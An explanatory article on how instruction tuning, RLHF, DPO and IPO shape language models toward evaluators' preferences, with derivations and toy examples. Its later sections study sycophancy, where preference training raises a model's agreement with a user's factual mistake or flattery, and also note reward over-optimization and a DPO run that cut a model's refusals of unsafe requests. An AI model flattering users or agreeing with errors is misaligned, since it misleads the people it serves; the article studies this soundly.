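# How RLHF and DPO differ from instruction tuning in shaping model outputs toward evaluators' preferences

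## What instruction tuning and preference training are, and who the evaluators are

Instruction tuning and preference training are two ways of turning a language model that predicts text into one that answers requests. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In preference training, they train it on judgements that one answer is better than another. The best-known preference training methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers usually apply after instruction tuning. Preference training carries the judges' tastes into the model's behaviour, but the example answers used in instruction tuning also reflect the tastes of whoever wrote them, and researchers disagree about how much of a model's character comes from each stage.

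### One prompt through the usual sequence

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it may not answer a request. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and wrote, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable guess about what text comes next, since requests of this sort often appear in lists of similar requests.

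In instruction tuning, a person writes a good response, called a demonstration, to a prompt, and training raises the probability of that response word by word. The objective is still next-word prediction, as in pretraining, but on different text. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired contractors to instruction-tune InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later assistants (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers can get demonstrations more cheaply by using templates to convert old datasets of translations or summaries into instructions, and increasingly they have another language model write the answers.

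The tuned model now responds to the moon-landing prompt, but the quality varies. One response may be accurate but too difficult for a child, while another may be charming but wrong. So the developers sample several responses to the same prompt, and an evaluator ranks them. Ouyang's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time. Each ranking is split into pairs, with one response marked chosen and the other rejected, so four responses give six pairs and nine give thirty-six.

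Preference training then shifts the model towards the chosen responses. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs. In RLHF, the developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for that last step. These needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses in place of the contractors.

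### Two kinds of record

The demonstration below comes from Sharma's Stanford lecture *The Post-Training Frontier*. Jurafsky and Martin adapted the preference pair from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons.

| | Demonstration | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. | "I've heard garlic is a great natural antibiotic. Does it help with colds?" |
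| Response | "A giant rocket ship blasted off from Earth carrying astronauts to the moon", followed by the moonwalk and the trip home with moon rocks. | Chosen: "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." Rejected: a reply that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. |
| Use in training | Makes this answer more likely. | Makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. |

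Unlike the demonstration, the garlic pair doesn't give the model an answer to copy. Neither reply is what a doctor would write, and the evaluator may have thought the chosen one was better than the other without thinking it was good. The record also doesn't include the evaluator's reason, which may have been the reply's caution, its brevity or its joke. Training on many thousands of pairs teaches the model whatever the chosen responses tend to have and the rejected ones lack, which can include properties nobody meant to reward.

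Preferences are a vaguer signal than demonstrations, but they are used mostly because they are easier to collect. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a person can prefer one answer to another without being able to write either. Sharma also describes three problems with imitating demonstrations. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer to copy. Imitation also penalises all wrong words alike. If the demonstration describes *Avatar* as a fantasy show, the objective treats "adventure" and "musical" as equally wrong, although "adventure" is much closer. Finally, people write mediocre answers, which the model learns to reproduce.

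Evaluators could score each response instead of comparing two, but scores are noisy. One person might give a summary of an earthquake report 4.1 and another might give it 6.6. People are more consistent when they rank two summaries.

### Policy, reward model, reference model

Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The probability of any one response is tiny. The model generates text in tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of forty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of less than one in a trillion. The logarithm is easier to work with because it turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of that forty-token response is about −27.7, and a more likely response has a value closer to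 zero. Instruction tuning and preference training both work by raising or lowering the log-probabilities of responses.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as a score. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs the score. Only differences between scores matter, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average zero. They used a reward model of six billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

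The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. It is normally the instruction-tuned model, though *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows the base model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of each response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. For a response with a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −25 under the reference model, the difference is 5. If the two models give every response the same probability, the divergence is zero.

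In RLHF, developers multiply this quantity by a coefficient, β, and subtract the result from the reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Developers need this penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the evaluators. Without it, a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score ends up producing responses that score well but that people don't like. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the reference model. Both methods start from the habits left by instruction tuning and penalize departures from them, which is one reason to expect instruction tuning to affect the final model.

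### Who evaluates

The classic evaluator is a hired annotator with written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, screening them partly on how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The researchers answered the contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

A label from such a person reflects both the annotator's own taste and the guideline the annotator applies. InstructGPT shows how much the guideline can matter. When contractors labelled the training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the priority. A contractor comparing a very obliging answer with a more careful one could properly rank them one way in the first task and the other way in the second, without any change in taste.

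The guidelines still left some decisions to contractors' own taste. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, contractors were told to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Even after screening, and with the same instructions, two contractors agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons. Because of cost, usually only one contractor labeled each comparison, so the training data do not show which labels another contractor would have reversed.

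Ouyang and colleagues also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. Most of what a reward model learned was therefore common to the contractors. The experiment doesn't show whether they agreed because they followed the same guideline or because they happened to share a taste. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

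In InstructGPT, at least, evaluators' preferences influenced the model before reinforcement learning began. The same contractors wrote the demonstrations under the researchers' guidance, and the researchers chose the final instruction-tuned model by its reward model score.

Users also act as evaluators. When they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, they usually judge that answer alone, without comparing it to another or following a guideline. Votes on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange rank several replies to one post, and developers have turned those rankings into preference pairs. Unlike annotators, users know what they meant to ask; Ouyang and colleagues warn that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misjudge its intent. But people often ask because they do not know the answer, and then a click is better evidence that the answer pleased them than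 that it was right.

The third kind of evaluator is an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 ranked responses from a range of models. The judge's prompt serves as the guideline, and its preferences come from its own training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists AI feedback as scalable but liable to inherit the judge's biases.

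### From Atari games to current practice

Christiano and colleagues published the founding work on RLHF in 2017, using it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, training them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, and their contractors preferred the results to those of a far larger model without such training. The reinforcement learning algorithm they used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO as a simpler alternative in 2023. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that they had tested it only on models of up to six billion parameters. DPO then spread quickly among developers of open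 models.

Developers have since added a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and in the third kind of training the judge is a program. This stage usually comes last. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The order is the same for the model that reasons at length before answering and the one that answers directly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) records the same stages for the previous generation.

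*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, uses 2.1 million examples for instruction tuning but only 150,000 preference pairs. InstructGPT used more preference data than instruction data, with about 33,000 prompts for comparisons, each yielding several pairs, and 13,000 for demonstrations.

Developers do not always follow this conventional order. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without instruction tuning it first. It received rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. For the V4 series of 2026, DeepSeek trained separate specialists by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to imitate them on responses it generated itself. Commercial developers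 also tend to repeat the process, collecting new comparisons and updating the reward model as they go, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Evaluators are still needed for qualities that no program can verify, such as the tact of a condolence letter, but they need not be people. In the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, the developers took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, set aside its human rankings, and used an existing open reward model to score every response. They collected no new human labels, so any human preferences in that stage came from the data that other people had used to train the reward model. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), an engineer's summary, describes a further step away from human evaluators, in which the model being trained judges its own outputs on tasks that are hard to verify, with minimal human annotation.

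So the feedback in what is called RLHF now sometimes doesn't come from humans. It is hard to say how far this holds for the leading commercial models, because their makers seldom disclose who did the labelling. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, but the entry for training labels in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* model card is "Undisclosed".

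## Theory: what each training objective asks of the model

The mathematics of training is the same whether a contractor, a user or an AI judge supplies the labels. As a toy example, suppose a user asks how wide the Great Wall of China must be for astronauts to see it from the Moon. The user is mistaken, because astronauts can't see it from there. The model has only four possible responses, with these current probabilities: A corrects the mistake curtly (0.40), B corrects it warmly (0.20), C agrees with the user and invents a width (0.30), and D refuses to answer (0.10). Its developers can train it further on demonstrations or on comparisons.

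### Instruction tuning copies frequencies

For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the instruction-tuning loss is

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y|x) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, y_t is the t-th token of the demonstration, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is small when the model gives the demonstration a high probability. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over all the demonstrations.

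Suppose 60 percent of the people writing demonstrations for this prompt wrote A, 30 percent wrote B, and 5 percent each wrote C and D. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the four responses in those proportions. This is because the loss equals the entropy of the demonstrations, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which is zero only when the two distributions match. The untrained model has an average loss of 1.21, and a model that matches the demonstrators has 0.97. A model that gives A 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each has 1.86, which is worse than the untrained model, even though A is the most common demonstration.

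So the loss doesn't identify a best answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives an example of why this matters. Developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe, but they don't want it to assert the misconception half the time. If half the demonstrations repeat the misconception, a model that minimizes the SFT loss will repeat it half the time too. Developers can avoid this by choosing demonstrations carefully, but the choice then reflects their own preferences. Most prompts in a real dataset occur only once, so the model matches frequencies across similar prompts. The formula doesn't determine which prompts the model will treat as similar.

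### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF needs a way to turn "B is better than A" into numbers. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of an evaluator preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Under this assumption, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes, a response that wins more than half its comparisons with another must have the higher reward. To fit a reward model r_φ, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over preference pairs with y⁺ chosen and y⁻ rejected:

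L_RM = −log σ(r_φ(x,y⁺) − r_φ(x,y⁻))

This is ordinary logistic regression. If evaluators rank more than two responses at once, a generalization called the Plackett–Luce model can handle the whole ranking.

In the example, let the rewards be 0 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D. Evaluators prefer the warm correction to the curt one 73 percent of the time. They are evenly split between the warm correction and the agreeable error, as they might be if they didn't know the facts about the wall.

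### The RLHF optimum

The policy is then trained to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π_θ

where π_ref is the reference model, in this case the model as it was before training. The policy that maximizes this is known exactly:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum.

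With β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's reference probability by e, about 2.72. The four products are 0.400, 0.544, 0.815 and 0.037. They add up to 1.796, and dividing each by that total gives the optimal probabilities.

| Response | Reference | Reward | SFT optimum | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, curt | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.223 | 0.097 |
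| B: correct, warm | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.360 |
| C: agrees with the error | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.454 | 0.540 |
| D: refusal | 0.10 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

After RLHF, the model's most common response is C, which is wrong. Evaluators liked B and C equally, but the reference model gave C more often, and RLHF preserves the ratio between responses with equal rewards. The ratio of B to C therefore stays at two to three for every value of β. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of A and D approach zero, and those of B and C approach 0.40 and 0.60. SFT does much better in this example, but only because the demonstrators seldom made the user's mistake.

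Preference training multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response that the reference model would almost never give needs a very large reward to become common. How large depends on β. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The optimum is hard to reach even when its formula is known. Developers can't differentiate through the sampling of discrete tokens, so they use reinforcement learning, classically PPO. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts β(log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from the score. Training then raises the log-probability of high-scoring responses and lowers that of low-scoring ones, usually comparing each score with the expected score as a baseline to make the updates less noisy. In the example, the reference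 model's average reward is 0.40, so early in training B and C are above the baseline, A is slightly below it, and D is far below it.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reach the same optimum without the sampling loop. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) puts typical vocabularies at more than 50,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 responses of forty tokens.

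The derivation starts from the formula for the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So the reward of a response can be read off from how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference model did, apart from a term that involves Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, and Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the same β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

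r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) = β log(π_opt(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_opt(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

The probabilities in the table are consistent with this. At β = 1, log(0.303/0.20) is 0.41 for B and log(0.223/0.40) is −0.59 for A. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between their rewards.

The last step is to replace the unknown π_opt with the policy in training, π_θ, and put the difference into the reward model's loss:

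L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))

This formula is easy to compute because it uses only the log-probabilities of two known responses under two models and requires no sampling. The policy serves as its own reward model, with an implicit reward r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(x,y⁻) − r̂(x,y⁺)) · (∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x))

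Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor sets the size of the step. It starts at one half, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, so pairs the policy ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this factor.

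"Direct Preference Optimization" sets β to 0.1 by default. At that value, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a change of 10 in the log-ratio of the two responses. This change is spread over many tokens, so the change per token can be small. If the chosen response has forty tokens and the whole change falls evenly on them, each token becomes about 28 percent more likely.

### DPO constrains only a ratio

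The DPO loss includes only the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose B is chosen over A, and β = 1. Before training, B has probability 0.20 and A has probability 0.40, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Most people would expect training to raise B's probability and lower A's. If both move to 0.30, the loss falls to 0.41.

But suppose that training instead lowers both A and B to 0.10. They are again equally likely, so the loss is again 0.41. The chosen response has lost half its probability, and C and D now share 0.80, up from 0.40. The loss for this pair is the same whether the extra probability goes to the refusal or to the error.

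In practice, the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses can both fall during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, or the preceding SFT phase. To test this, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which contained a statement the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they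 trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The effect also appeared in base models that had not gone through an SFT phase.

They attribute this to the similarity between the two responses. A language model represents its state as a vector and scores each candidate token by comparing that vector with one stored for the token. In the one-token case, DPO pushes the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may happen to favour "Yes".

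The same paper includes a more realistic case than one-token answers. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They then scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, and removed the most similar pairs. This prevented the drop and worked better than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term on the chosen responses.

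### What preference training adds to imitation

SFT has no direct way to mark a response as bad. It makes a bad response less likely only by making the demonstrations more likely. In preference training, DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected response, and PPO directly lowers the probability of samples with low scores.

Adding a negative term to the objective doesn't by itself make training differ from SFT. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that treats each demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. It proves that the expected update in the linear version of this method is exactly the same as in SFT. Because probabilities must add up to one, pushing down everything the model samples by the same amount, regardless of quality, cancels out on average. The negative term is useful when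 an evaluator has judged which responses should become less likely.

Evaluators also judge the response as a whole. If a forty-token answer has one wrong word, the SFT loss counts it as one token out of forty, while an evaluator may reject the entire answer. An accurate paraphrase of the demonstration can have a high SFT loss even though an evaluator may like it just as well. Srivastava and Aggarwal say that supervised learning can teach coherence or safety if the examples show enough of it, but that the loss is only an indirect proxy for those qualities. Whole-response judgements also have a drawback, since training on them lowers the probability of the sensible sentences in a rejected answer.

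The judgement is also relative, so the chosen answer need not be good, as with the garlic replies. Adding 10 to all four rewards in the example would not change any comparison or optimum, because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels. A demonstration at least implies that somebody thought the answer was worth giving.

PPO trains the model on responses it generates itself, and these change as the model changes during training. SFT trains the model to continue text that a demonstrator began, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Standard DPO doesn't sample from the model during training either. Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons of responses from the reference model, but in practice developers reuse public datasets of responses from other models. For one such dataset, whose responses came from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned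 their model on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation of DPO suggests that it should end in the same place as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, and Swamy and colleagues set out more of them:

- Evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reference model gives every response some probability, and β is greater than zero.
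- The reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.
- The policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum.
- Both methods use the same comparisons and the same reference model, and each finds the exact optimum of its objective.

The list doesn't require plenty of data because, according to Swamy and colleagues, the two methods have the same set of optima however few comparisons there are. But with few comparisons, that set is large. Suppose that in the bad outcome from before, with A and B at 0.10 each, C rises to 0.70 and D stays at 0.10. At β = 1, this is also the exact RLHF optimum for a reward model that scores A at −1.39, B at −0.69, C at 0.85 and D at 0. That reward model fits the single comparison of B with A as well as a sensible one. The solution a real training run reaches depends on how the network generalizes to responses nobody compared, which the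 theorem doesn't cover.

The two methods also apply the penalty differently. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint in DPO is only implicit, through the reference model's presence in the loss. RLHF computes the penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and the policy drifts until it produces that response half the time. RLHF will sample the response and, at β = 1, subtract about 20 from its score, so the drift continues only if the reward model gives the response a very high score. DPO never samples the response, so it does not apply this penalty. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows this problem formally for IPO, a related method. When the data compare only two responses, the loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities, but a third response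 can take the rest of the probability, and the divergence from the reference model can then be unbounded.

### The IPO objection

The first condition on the list, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, has attracted the most criticism. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues distinguish two approximations in RLHF. The first is that scores for single responses can replace comparisons between pairs, and the second is that a reward model trained on the collected comparisons will also be accurate on new responses from the policy. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the first.

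The first can fail when evaluators disagree. Suppose one evaluator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three evaluators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Swamy and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model for most of their own analysis, but they say it isn't a reasonable assumption for data pooled across many raters.

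Complete agreement among evaluators also causes a problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats. For any positive β, the DPO loss on that pair therefore keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, without limit. When only one person labels each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT, every pair in the data looks unanimous.

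The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their general objective, which maximizes some function of the probability that a response wins its comparison, minus the usual KL penalty. Using the log-odds of winning leads back to DPO. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed one. In the terms of *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), it minimizes the original RLHF loss with a different reward. The resulting loss is a squared error:

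L_IPO = (log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β))²

This sets a finite target for the gap. If a share p of evaluators prefer the chosen response, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of log(p/(1−p))/β, and the IPO loss is lowest at (2p−1)/(2β). The table gives both for β = 1.

| Share preferring the chosen response | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
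| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent agreement more than doubles the gap under DPO but increases it much less under IPO. In a small synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so the gap never becomes infinite, and how much the choice between DPO and IPO matters for a large model is an empirical question.

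*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a fixed margin over the reference model's ratio. If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that margin, the policy can reach zero loss and still rank the rejected response higher. In the toy example, the reference model gives A twice as often as B, so if every evaluator prefers B, IPO at β = 1 stops when B reaches 82 percent of A's probability. IPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because it constrains only a ratio. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO instead of DPO.

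### Why training on the model's own samples can still help

Developers of the strongest models still train a reward model and sample from the policy, and Swamy and colleagues cite a series of comparisons of methods in which on-policy ones did better. This is puzzling if DPO and RLHF can share an optimum, because the extra steps can't add information about the evaluators' preferences. The reward model is trained only on the evaluators' comparisons, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements.

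To find out why, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss and settings and changing only the training data. One version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries as a new preference pair. The second version won more often with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of this on-policy training also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

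Several explanations for the improvement over ordinary DPO did poorly in tests. The optimizer and the penalty can't be the reason, because both versions used the same ones. If extra samples simply made optimization easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it made almost no difference. Another possible explanation was that reward models might benefit more than policies from varied data, but the improvement remained when all the comparisons came from one model.

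They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An ordinary reward model takes a finished response and gives it a single score. DPO's implicit reward model builds its score from individual token probabilities, so it must learn to write in order to judge. With a limited number of comparisons, the simpler task is easier to learn accurately. The ordinary reward models did predict evaluators' choices better than the implicit ones on held-out comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

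If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which left it little to write, and on-policy training gained at most about one percentage point. GPT-4o supplied the labels, but it had also labelled an earlier test with full-length summaries, where the gain was clear, so the change of labeller probably doesn't explain the small gain. In the second test, they replaced evaluators' preferences with a score for how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. Judging by that score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. On-policy training gave no improvement in this test.

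These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but they all concern summarisation. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the best policy directly. They saw no sign of this in their data, where the on-policy version stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead as they varied the share of the comparisons used for training.

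## Theory: how a leaning among evaluators grows in the model

In the Great Wall example, RLHF at β = 1 raised the share of responses that agree with the user's mistake from 30 to 45 percent, although evaluators liked the warm correction just as much. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training increases it.

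### When a behaviour becomes more common

Let g(x,y) be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The RLHF optimum changes how often the behaviour occurs by

E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

where the covariance is over responses sampled from the reference model. Z is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among those responses, it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here. Their exp(βr) is therefore exp(r/β) here, and a small β in their theorems means a strong penalty.

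The formula reproduces the earlier result. Let g be 1 for response C, which agrees with the error, and 0 for the other three. At β = 1, the average of g · exp(r) is 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.8155. The product of the separate averages, 0.30 for g and Z = 1.796 for exp(r), is 0.5388. The covariance is the difference between these two figures, 0.277. Dividing it by Z gives 0.154, which raises the probability of C from 0.300 to 0.454.

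For a yes-or-no behaviour, the change also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the behaviour's share under the reference model, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses that show it, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost never shows the behaviour. If instruction tuning had left C at 1 percent, with the other responses in their old proportions, RLHF at β = 1 would raise it only to 1.9 percent. The amount of sycophancy that preference training adds therefore depends partly on how much remained after the earlier stages.

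When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, and whether the behaviour grows depends only on whether responses that show it score higher on average than those that don't. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring responses have more influence and can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the reference model's responses agree with the user and all have a reward of 1. The other half correct the user; nine in ten of these have a reward of 0, and one in ten is excellent, with a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and at β = 5 its share grows slightly, from 50 to 51 percent. At β = 1 its share falls to 15 percent because the excellent corrections become much more likely. Similarly, a few very highly scored flattering answers could make flattery more common even if its average reward were lower.

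Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Developers sample N responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which multiplies a response's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, a response at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and one at the top becomes 16 times more likely. Again, the behaviours that become more common are those overrepresented among high-scoring responses.

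### From annotators' choices to the reward

Optimization amplifies a leaning already in the reward, so Shapira and colleagues next ask what in the annotators' choices creates it. The reward model can learn which kind of response is better only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a non-agreeing one. For each such mixed pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. The average over pairs drawn from the reference model is their mixed-pair bias statistic.

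Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their rewards, so the statistic equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and non-agreeing responses. In the toy example, C's log-odds are 1 against the curt correction, 0 against the warm one and 2 against the refusal. Their average is 0.857 when weighted by how often the reference model gives each of those three responses. This equals C's reward of 1 minus the other three's weighted average reward of 0.143.

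The statistic can be positive even if annotators favour neither side of a debate, because they may reward agreement both with a user who thinks a tax is too high and with one who thinks it is too low. Adding prompts from both sides wouldn't remove this leaning, because the reward model learns to score responses higher when they agree with the user, whatever the user's view.

Replacing the statistic with a count of how often annotators choose the agreeing response can give the wrong sign, because a count ignores how lopsided each choice is. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing responses are polite and beat a correction 65 percent of the time, while the rest are gross flattery and win 1 percent of the time. Annotators then choose the agreeing response in 52 percent of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.62 for the polite responses and −4.60 for the flattery, and their weighted average is −0.42,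 so agreement has the lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins almost every comparison, provided the rare losses are lopsided enough.

The average reward determines whether agreement rises or falls only when the penalty is strong. If half the reference model's responses agree and every correction has a reward of zero, agreement in this example falls from 50 to 49 percent at β = 10. At β = 1 it rises to 60 percent, because training removes most of the gross flattery and favours the polite agreement. Neither a count of choices nor the bias statistic reliably predicts the direction of change at every β.

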